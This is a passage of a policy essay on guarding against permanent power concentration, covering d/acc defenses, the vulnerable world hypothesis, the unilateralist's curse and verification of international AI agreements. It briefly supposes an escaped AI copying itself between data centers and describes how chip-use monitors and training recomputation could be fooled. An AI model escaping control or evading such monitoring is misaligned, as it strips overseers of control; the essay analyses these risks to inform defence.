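| | One ruler | Twenty rulers with equal territories |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of territory with good values | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Chance that at least one territory has good values | 20 percent | 99 percent |
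| Expected share of territory with mass suffering | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Chance that at least one territory has mass suffering | 5 percent | 64 percent |

Dividing the territory changes the spread of outcomes but not the average, so someone who simply adds up the suffering has no reason to prefer twenty rulers or one. Someone who mainly wants a good society to exist somewhere should strongly prefer twenty. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for even one territory of mass torture should prefer one, at least on these figures.

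The real figures would differ, though. If MacAskill is right about the character of dictators, a person who conquered the world would probably be crueler than the average of twenty rulers, which favors division. But the rulers might share mistakes. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that almost every society so far has made serious moral errors, and that settlers could copy today's errors throughout the universe and impose them on vast numbers of digital minds. If all twenty rulers believed that digital minds could not suffer, dividing the territory would not protect them.

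The case for a guardian is strongest when there is mass suffering inside a protected territory. A decent guardian could enforce a ban on torture everywhere, whereas neighbors who could not invade would have to persuade or pay the torturer to stop. But a cruel guardian could inflict the same suffering everywhere, and nobody would be left outside its control to take in refugees.

Rivals could instead agree on a ban before anyone left the solar system, perhaps with an AI on every probe to enforce it. They would have to agree while each still needed the others' chips, trade or consent, because a ruler who already held a well-defended star system would need nothing from the others and have no reason to sign.

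## Can defensive technology do a guardian's work?

Defensive technology would keep people safe by making attacks fail, so they wouldn't need a guardian strong enough to police everyone else. Buterin has promoted this approach since November 2023 under the name d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, where "differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others.

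### What d/acc would build

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, wants stronger defenses in four areas:

| Area | Threat | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, solar power with batteries |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, wastewater monitoring, vaccines that local medical facilities can make |
| Computers | Hacking | Secure chips, programs with mathematical proofs that they work as intended |
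| Information | Fraud and manipulation | Crowdsourced fact-checking, prediction markets |

Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. A day after scientists publish its genetic sequence, pocket air testers can detect it. Filters already clean most indoor air. Some people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. The outbreak ends within two months, although only 60 percent of people cooperate and nobody forces them to.

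Filters could plausibly help stop an outbreak even if only some people take further precautions. If each infected person would normally infect three others, filters that halve transmission would reduce that number to 1.5. If 60 percent of people then cut the infections they pass on by 70 percent, it would fall to 0.87, and the outbreak would shrink because the number is below 1.

Buterin also thinks easy defense helps free societies survive. His examples are Switzerland, a democracy protected by its mountains, and the self-governing peoples of highland Southeast Asia. People who can protect themselves don't have to obey a strong ruler to be safe. Where attack is easy, somebody may offer to protect everyone and then stay in charge for good. This explains well why frightened people want a guardian, but the examples are hand-picked, since mountains and nuclear weapons also protect North Korea's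 government.

Partial progress toward strong defenses could be worse than none. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and small. They do worst in between, where they have to arm heavily and any war is large. But this ranking includes only the costs of weapons and war. If a quick conquest could become permanent, a large offensive advantage would be the most dangerous case.

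Markets may not supply enough defensive technology. Someone who installs a good air filter also protects visitors, who pay nothing for it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, describes safety as an undersupplied public good and points out that Buterin left open how markets should change. Buterin has since suggested making the owners of hacked equipment liable for the damage an AI does with it, which would give them a reason to secure it.

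The objection Buterin found most compelling is that very capable AI may be three years away, which is too soon to rebuild the world's hospitals and software. In response, Buterin proposes a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. Buterin calls this a stopgap because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

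Together, the three bodies would be a guardian with one narrow power. Any of them could halt the world's large AI systems by refusing to sign, but none could tell those systems what to do. That makes the power much harder to turn into permanent rule. A halt might still help a country that had secretly built chips without the lock, because it would stop everyone else's systems.

### A weapon that anyone could make

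Bostrom makes the main argument that defense will not be enough in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if they had been easy to make. They need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough to make a bomb. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. Closing every physics department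 would have made people wonder why, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass.

The hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely as long as three conditions hold:

1. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
2. No reliable mechanism makes countries cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
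3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

If one person in a million would use a weapon capable of destroying civilization, there are about 8,000 such people, and threats of punishment will not stop them all. Making people kinder would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the group would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because one person with a destructive enough weapon could still cause the catastrophe.

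Bostrom concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing everywhere. In one illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings for suspicious behavior, and officers step in. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Governments would have to build the system before anyone discovered the weapon, since instructions could spread within hours. They would also need a way to make every country take part, because one unwatched country could be enough for a catastrophe.

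Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question and doesn't say that the benefits of such a system would outweigh its dangers. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom acknowledges that people who know they are being recorded may become guarded and conventional. That would be especially harmful to a long reflection, because the tags might keep everyone alive through it but discourage the unpopular ideas it was meant to explore.

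### How the balance changes with scale

The usual measure of the balance between offense and defense is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given defense. If beating $1 million of defenses takes $3 million, the ratio is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, as Germany went around France's Maginot Line in 1940. Doubling the wall's length to cover the whole border could make it far more than twice as effective.

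Their model of software security works in a similar way. A program has N hidden flaws, and the attacker and the defender each search for them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker's effort is enough to find A flaws and the defender's is enough to find D, the expected number of usable flaws is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

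| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws for an attacker making the same effort | Usable flaws for an attacker making twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and then the defender. The last column, which matters most for a balance of power, shows that a rival with twice the resources has a large advantage in the middle of the table and none at the end. If defenders could reach that point, a small country's computers might be safe even from a country that had outgrown all the others.

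The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that both sides know what to search for. A country with much better AI might find a kind of attack its rivals had never considered. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Buterin said the worst case was a sudden leap, such as a breakthrough in nanotechnology, that let its discoverer take over everything before anyone else could respond.

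Missile defense probably never reaches the point where more spending by both sides helps the defender. If each interceptor has a chance P of hitting its target, and each missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting its own, an attack by A missiles on D interceptors should score

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

hits. With P at 90 percent, Q at 100 percent and one interceptor per missile, ten missiles score one hit and 1,000 missiles score 100. To keep the number at one, the defender would need 3,000 interceptors against the 1,000 missiles. A solid wall of interceptors would solve the problem, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that anyone could build one, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

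### Software and encryption

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding software flaws. Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes the company's report that the model could identify and exploit flaws unknown to a program's makers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of large American technology companies access before almost anyone else.

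Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these companies with Chinese and Russian ones that had no access. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as fast as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. Attackers therefore did about as much damage as before but gained nothing from the extra flaws.

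This is encouraging evidence for d/acc, but it comes from a case in which defenders got a powerful tool first, and it doesn't show what will happen once attackers have equally good models.

Finding flaws has also turned out to be easier than fixing them. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that by November 13 the year's count of publicly disclosed flaws had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with the flaws that Mythos found. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, apparently in part because rushed repairs broke other things. Alspach (2026) reports in *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* that many companies can take weeks or months to install a fix. During that time, attackers can learn from the published fix where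 the flaw is.

These problems probably belong in the middle rows of the table. Defenders could reach the last row if AI wrote new programs with few flaws, or with proofs that rule out whole types of flaw, and installed repairs automatically. Nobody knows how long that would take.

Early access for one country's companies also creates a security dilemma. Mosk notes that it makes software security unequal between countries. Chinese officials have to assume that a model protecting American software could also attack Chinese software. Sharing the model with Chinese companies would remove the inequality, but it would give China the same means of attack.

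Encryption comes closer than ordinary software to giving defenders a lasting advantage. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

A mathematical discovery can make all that searching unnecessary. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a code meant to resist quantum computers, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Many other codes of this kind rely on lattice problems, and on November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on these problems, with results found by an internal Claude model. The news site The Record reported in December that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice codes. The Cryptography Incident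 Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in an initial assessment that the attack doesn't break the current American standards, but the group expected the attack to improve. The US standards agency, NIST, said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

The lattice codes have survived so far, but a long reflection would test them for much longer. An eavesdropper can store messages today and read them once somebody finds the mathematics to break the code. To keep a secret for 80 years, a code has to withstand 80 years of discoveries, many of them by AI. Combining codes that rely on different mathematical problems would make it less likely that one discovery exposes everything.

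### Disease

Covid vaccines took about a year to develop, and a faster or deadlier disease might do too much damage in that time. Filters and masks work from the first day, before anyone has identified the germ. They also work against several diseases at once, whereas each disease may need its own vaccine. Buterin's preference for clean air therefore seems sound, especially against new engineered diseases.

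Mirror life would be much harder to defend against. The proteins in all known organisms consist of molecules with the same handedness, and a mirror bacterium would use their mirror images. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and the microbes that normally eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them. Filters and masks would still catch mirror bacteria, but they can't protect forests or wheat fields.

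The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade, which gives governments time to stop the groups that could do it. Those groups are few, because the work would need rare skills and expensive laboratories.

### Missiles and drones

During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel. Israel reported stopping about 86 percent of those it tried to intercept. Those interceptions saved many lives, but the same success rate would not protect a country from nuclear weapons. If the defense tried to intercept 100 nuclear missiles, about 14 would get through.

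Drones give defenders a better chance. They can hover, coordinate with one another and attack several targets in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think a large enough defensive swarm might fill the air around the place it protects. But drones also help attackers. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones, hidden in trucks and driven deep into Russia, to damage bombers that form part of Russia's nuclear force. The same year Ukraine began shooting down attack drones worth tens of thousands of dollars with interceptors that cost a few thousand. Such interceptors can protect a city that expects an attack, but they are much less useful to an airfield whose commanders think the enemy is thousands of kilometers away.

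### One gap in the defenses

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a post on LessWrong, generalizes from cases like mirror life to an objection to d/acc. The post argues that defenders have to cover every point because attackers can choose the weakest one. An attacker can get around good disease control by releasing two pandemics at once, or around missile defenses by putting the bomb in a shipping container. Even strong defenses leave a large total risk. If there are ten possible weapons and an independent 95 percent chance of finding an adequate defense against each, the chance of finding defenses against all ten is only about 60 percent.

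The post concludes that the United States and China should jointly control the most powerful AI and keep everyone else from building it. Most people might still live well, because providing for them would cost the rulers very little, and at least a few of the rulers would probably want to.

One answer is to restrict only the weapons that cannot be defended against. Bostrom suggests that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines. Governments could also screen people who work with the most dangerous germs. These controls would require wide cooperation, but nobody would have to wear a surveillance tag. Similar controls have helped limit nuclear weapons to nine states. They work when a weapon needs rare materials or skills, but would be useless against a bomb made of glass and a battery. Someone who thinks such a weapon is likely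 has a strong reason to want a guardian despite the dangers.

Even if someone will eventually invent every possible weapon, defenders can also gain from having the protection first, as the companies in Project Glasswing did. Buterin thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. A head start could be enough for a reflection that lasts a few decades, but it would help little with one that lasts 10,000 years, because every dangerous invention would probably have been made long before the end.

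A commenter on the post rejects its goal, arguing that the weak need some power to harm the strong. Knights could exploit peasants until a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, and the commenter says this change made democracy possible. Rulers who face no such threat might be generous, but many people enjoy having power over others more than being generous. The commenter also doubts that a small group could ever defeat an army, however much harm it did.

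The history is too simple, since well-armed governments have ruled unarmed people both well and badly. But the worry about rulers whom nobody can hurt is serious, and the post's plan depends on their goodwill lasting forever. The argument works much better for guns than for germs, because a peasant can aim a gun at a particular knight, while a plague also kills other peasants. Small countries and communities could keep weapons that deter invasion without anyone having weapons that could end civilization.

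### Minds are harder to defend than borders

Good defenses could protect people's bodies, data and territory, but a long reflection also needs people to form their own judgments. Someone who could persuade most of the world to accept one set of values could undermine that reflection without invading anyone.

Buterin recommends tools such as Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Users write notes on misleading posts, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. A group therefore cannot get a note published just by having more members. But most proposed notes never get that agreement, and the system is weakest on the questions that divide people most, which are the ones a long reflection would be about.

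AI could make the problem much worse. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 AI models could change political opinions in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Changing someone's opinion on a political issue is far from permanently changing their deepest values, but a government or company could use AI to hold such conversations with billions of people at once.

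An attack is much harder to identify when someone changes another person's mind than when a thief breaks into a bank's computers, because good arguments change minds too. Blocking every persuasive message would end the reflection, so a filter would have to block only manipulation. That would require a definition of manipulation, and whoever wrote it could decide which ideas people heard.

People could instead choose their own filters, perhaps AI assistants that warn them about false claims and emotional tricks. These would fit what *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) calls "sanctuary technology", which provides safety without taking away people's freedom. But an assistant that somebody trusts for years is well placed to change their values, and if most people used assistants from one company, that company would have more influence over the reflection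 than any censor has had. With several independent makers, people could at least compare assistants' effects. If one company's users all drifted toward the same opinion while everyone else's views stayed varied, outsiders could notice and warn them, though by then the users might trust their assistants more than the outsiders.

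## What happens when any one of many actors can act irreversibly?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is about people willing to do harm, but someone with good intentions could also end a long reflection by mistakenly judging that an irreversible step is good and taking it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this mistake, which it calls the unilateralist's curse, becomes likely when many actors can each take the step alone, even if all of them are careful and want the same thing.

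In one example, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth makes a more hopeful estimate of the effects and goes ahead, and everyone has to live with the result. The average of the twenty estimates would probably have been close to the truth, but the country with the highest estimate determined the outcome. Auctions have the same problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

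### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Let V be the true value of an act, negative if it would do more harm than good. Each of N actors estimates V with an independent random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1), the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is

1 − Φ(−V)^N

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. When V is −1, an actor goes ahead only after erring upward by more than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time.

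| Actors | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Estimate each should require before acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 percent | above 0 |
| 2 | 29 percent | above 0.39 |
| 5 | 58 percent | above 0.83 |
| 20 | 97 percent | above 1.38 |

The last column shows the bar that would bring the group's risk of this mistake down to a single actor's 16 percent. With twenty actors, each would have to expect a benefit larger than the harm the act would actually do before acting. Bostrom and colleagues instead choose the bar that gives the best average result when acts are as likely to be good as bad, which is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

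A higher bar prevents fewer good acts than it seems to, because in a large group somebody will probably clear it when an act really is good. If V were +1, at least one of five actors using the bar of 0.83 would go ahead 99 percent of the time.

### The horsepox virus

In 2016 a team under the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta built the horsepox virus from DNA fragments ordered by mail. Horsepox doesn't make people ill, but the same method could produce its close relative, the smallpox virus, which a worldwide campaign had eradicated about forty years earlier. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine.

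Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the synthesis of horsepox virus was a case of the unilateralist's curse. If 100 scientists each consider making the virus, it stays unmade only if all 100 decide against it. Publication worked similarly. According to Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, two leading journals rejected the paper before a third, *PLOS One*, published it. American rules on dangerous research did not require a review, because horsepox was not on the list of regulated germs and the funding was private. The journal's own committee reviewed the paper and judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

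Experts still disagree about whether that was a mistake. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) found the benefits weak, because newer smallpox vaccines already avoided the worst side effects and the US government had no interest in paying for another. *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018) replies that skilled scientists could already have worked out the method from published papers, that four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated their article, and that such techniques may help treat cancer.

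Tonix's chief executive, Seth Lederman, said he would not have been interested in making the virus if he had known that a natural sample was obtainable. KPBS (2018) reports that Evans had found one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014. Sharing that information might have prevented the experiment, though perhaps not, since Lentzos notes that the CDC would not let the team use its sample commercially. The company's hope of profit also makes this an imperfect example of the unilateralist's curse, which is supposed to affect people who care only about the common good.

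### Better advice, and more people who can act

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, thinks that existing institutions already control much of the problem. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new molecule does little harm, because years of testing follow before anyone sells it as a drug. He thinks the curse is more serious where such checks are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

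For a long reflection, the worrying acts would include releasing an AI that copies itself, sending probes to other stars, or creating billions of digital minds. AI advisers could help people estimate the value of such acts more accurately. If they halved the errors, the chance that at least one of twenty actors took a step worth −1 would fall from 97 to 37 percent. But AI would also enable more people to act, and with about 150 actors the chance would return to 97 percent even with the halved errors.

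Checking one's reasoning with other people helps in the same way. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives an example in which ten organizations each misjudge a difficult question 10 percent of the time, so there is a 65 percent chance that at least one acts wrongly. If internal and external criticism cut each organization's error rate to 3 percent, that chance would fall to 26 percent.

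### When everyone asks similar machines

These figures assume that the actors make independent mistakes, and actors who consult similar AI models probably won't. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. As AI improves, its advice may therefore become both better and less varied.

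Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, since there are fewer outliers. Kim and colleagues saw this in a simulation of hiring, where an applicant needs only one firm's approval, just as a harmful act needs only one willing actor. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had judged independently, nearly every applicant would have got at least one interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about a fifth of applicants got none.

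But shared errors also ruin the most natural remedy, averaging everyone's estimates and acting on the result. The next table applies Spiro's figure to twenty actors and an act worth −1, on the pessimistic assumption that people adopt their models' answers.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one estimate favors the act | 97 percent | 45 percent |
| The average estimate favors the act | less than 0.001 percent | 13 percent |

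Averaging twenty correlated estimates is hardly better than trusting one actor, who would be wrong 16 percent of the time. Correlated errors also weaken voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84 percent of questions, compared with about 90 percent for the best single model. A group that voted this way before taking an irreversible step could see near-unanimous agreement and mistake it for strong evidence.

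So far, people don't seem to copy the models very closely. Spiro found no sign that AI errors had spread to a community of skilled forecasters, although the test could easily have missed a small effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that software developers' work stayed varied in the choices they made themselves and converged in those they left to AI. That suggests people could take the simple precaution of writing down their own judgment of an irreversible act before they ask an AI.

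### When actors want different things

Better information cannot remove disagreements about values. A religious community that believes it has a duty to settle the stars could know every fact its critics know and still launch. If half the variance in the twenty actors' verdicts came from errors and half from differences in what they care about, perfect advice would eliminate the errors but reduce the chance that somebody went ahead only from 97 to 81 percent.

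An actor with different goals would also have less reason to defer. Nineteen refusals are strong evidence that the twentieth actor has misjudged something if all twenty share a goal, but otherwise they may show only that the others want something else. The unilateralist's curse then becomes an ordinary conflict in which one party makes the rest worse off, and urging humility won't resolve it.

### Which remedies need an enforcer?

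Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Someone who is acting for the common good, and who could go ahead alone, should become less willing to do so by just enough to cancel the curse. There are several ways to follow it, with very different results. These are the figures for five actors with independent errors:

| Rule | A bad act (−1) goes ahead | A good act (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
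| Anyone may act | 58 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| Anyone may act on an estimate above 0.83 | 16 percent | 99 percent |
| One member, chosen arbitrarily, decides | 16 percent | 84 percent |
| Majority vote | 3 percent | 97 percent |
| The group acts on its average estimate | 1 percent | 99 percent |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.3 percent | 82 percent |
| All five must agree | 0.01 percent | 42 percent |

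**Raising one's own bar** for acting requires no meeting, treaty or police. An actor only has to know roughly how many others could do the same thing. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* describes the reasoning. An actor's decision matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have probably seen a problem that it missed, so it should hold back. But if everyone reasons this way, the others' inaction is no longer evidence of a problem, and the actor should trust its own judgment after all. The stable solution is to act only some of the time. With fifteen actors whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time, each one with a favorable impression should go ahead about 15 percent of the time. If the act is harmful, the chance that someone takes it then falls from 99 percent to 43 percent. A majority vote would reduce it to about 2 percent.

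The bad act becomes much more likely if even a few actors ignore the bar of 1.38. If one of twenty ignores it, the chance rises from 16 to 29 percent, and if five do, it rises to 63 percent. These actors need not have bad intentions. *Digital minds advocacy* cites evidence that people in policy, AI research, medicine and law often reason in the way that produces the unilateralist's curse.

**Pooling information** can also work without an enforcer, because someone whose mind is changed by the information no longer wants to act. It fails when sharing the information is itself dangerous. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, scientists have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. They can't consult every laboratory in the world without revealing what they've made.

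**Voting and deference** work only if actors who disagree with the outcome comply. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference set guidelines in February 1975. But the profession was small, and the pause lasted less than a year. Deferring to national law works within one country, but across countries it lets the most permissive one decide for the world.

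**Waiting periods** give an actor time to find its own mistake. Requiring a second favorable judgment a year after the first would, at best, cut the chance that at least one of twenty actors commits a bad act from 97 to 40 percent. That assumes the two judgments are completely independent, but the same people using the same AI would probably repeat much of their error. Announcing the wait publicly also lets others object or prepare to stop the act.

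All of these are harder to sustain when acting first brings power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome, and that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. A government that fears falling behind has a motive to abandon its higher bar and skip the wait, so voluntary restraint would need backing from agreements that let rivals check each other's compliance.

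### The danger of giving everyone a veto

The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block an act. If each of twenty actors can block an act worth +1, the chance that all of them approve it is only 3 percent, because the actor with the most pessimistic estimate decides. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto resolutions in this way. Their vetoes often reflect national interest, but even if all five had the same goal, they would block many good resolutions by honest mistake.

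*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that conformity has historically been the greater danger. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War as a harder case for their principle, since most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg.

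A better answer is to apply the principle only to acts that could do permanent damage to everyone. Other doctors could test Semmelweis's claim, and would have lost little if he had been wrong. Tubman's opponents didn't share her goal, so the model doesn't describe her case. A long reflection needs many people like them. Under Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for deferring to the group, "comply in action, defy in thought", people would be free to argue for anything as long as they didn't impose it on the world alone.

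Some irreversible acts can't wait for everyone to agree, though. If an escaped AI were copying itself from one data center to the next, a single government that doubted the evidence could delay the response until it was useless. Requiring only four of five governments to agree would avoid that and still stop nearly all bad acts, provided the five weren't all relying on the same mistaken adviser.

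Doing nothing can also be permanent. If ending the reflection required everyone's consent, one ruler who benefited from the existing order could prolong the reflection forever without breaking any rule.

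## Can rivals check each other's promises about AI?

A government that has promised to hold back its AI might gain a decisive advantage over its rivals by breaking the promise. Most treaties rely on punishment after a breach. If one country raises its tariffs, for example, the others can raise theirs. But rivals would be too weak to punish a government that had gained a decisive advantage, so they have to detect the breach and stop it before it succeeds.

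### How good the checks must be

Let G be what a party gains if its breach succeeds, L what it loses if the others stop it, and s the chance that they do. Compared with keeping the agreement, a breach is worth on average

(1 − s) × G − s × L

This is negative, so the party does better to comply, when

s > G / (G + L)

If the gain from a successful breach (G) equals the loss from being stopped (L), the others need a chance of stopping it (s) above 50 percent to deter it. They need about 91 percent if G is ten times L, and about 99 percent if G is 100 times L. Heavier penalties raise L, but the others may hesitate to carry out a penalty as heavy as war or sabotage, which lowers s.

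Noticing a breach does not guarantee that it will be stopped. If the other parties stop 95 percent of the breaches that inspectors notice, inspectors have to notice 96 percent of all breaches for 91 percent to be stopped.

Fear of the other side raises the required s further. Suppose G is ten times L, and a party sees a 10 percent chance that its rival will cheat and win, in which case the party would lose 100 times L. Cheating successfully would remove this expected loss of ten times L, so G in effect doubles and s has to exceed 95 percent.

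The checks also have to work within the breakout time, which was Baruch's main worry in 1946. Suppose that inspectors take 30 days to notice a breach, governments take 45 to agree on what it means, and stopping it takes another 15. Those 90 days are short enough if the breakout time is a year, but if it is two months, the agreement fails even if inspectors catch every breach.

### What inspectors could see

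*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, divides the inspectors' job in two. Inspectors must confirm that the work a country declares follows the rules, and that the country isn't doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centers. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
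|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing a country could do | Feasible soon for new chips, harder for those already sold |
| Inspecting data centers | Whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips | Cameras and guarded gates are already standard, but inspectors would need access |
| Hardware that reports or limits its own use | What each chip did, and how much | Basic security features exist, but not versions that rivals could trust |
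| Outside sensors | Whether a chip's activity fits what its owner declared | Early experiments and designs |
| Recomputing samples of declared work | Whether the declared training produced the declared model | Methods exist, but a determined state might fool them |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Breaches of any kind, including hidden sites | Ready now, but nobody knows how reliable |

Counting chips is the simplest method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that joint monitoring of everything entering and leaving a data center would be feasible within two years. The American and Soviet governments agreed to similar monitoring under START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. But if a country has ten million chips and inspectors lose track of even 1 percent, it could fill a large secret data center with the missing 100,000.

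Even a perfect count doesn't show what the chips are used for. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let a technical body restrict how fast chips exchange data. Large training runs need rapid exchange between many chips, while running a finished model for customers needs much less. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards, is harder to distinguish from serving customers because the model spends much of that training generating answers.

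The electric current a chip draws may also reveal that it is training an AI model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current drawn by a graphics processor, the usual kind of AI chip, for 23.4 hours. A detector fitted only to permitted activity (sitting idle or running finished models) flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods when the chip was training, even when the researchers tried five ways of hiding it. When they alternated training with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

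The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the readings. A worse problem is that an operator can secretly train a model while inspectors record the "permitted" activity, which makes the detector accept training as normal. It may then miss later training without any sign of trouble. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control the first recording themselves.

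Recomputation can test whether a declared training run took place. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between them, and inspectors rerun a random selection. If the developer had falsified 5 percent of the intervals, 60 checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But inspectors may find it difficult to recognize. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that an honest rerun won't match the original exactly, because small differences in software and chips change the arithmetic. Inspectors have to allow some margin, and a dishonest developer can try to stay within it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favors cryptographic proofs, which don't require anyone to trust the hardware but still take a great deal of computation.

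Checking the work a developer declares doesn't reveal work it left out. To detect that, inspectors have to add up the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done. If this comparison is accurate only to within 3 percent, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 3,000 of them.

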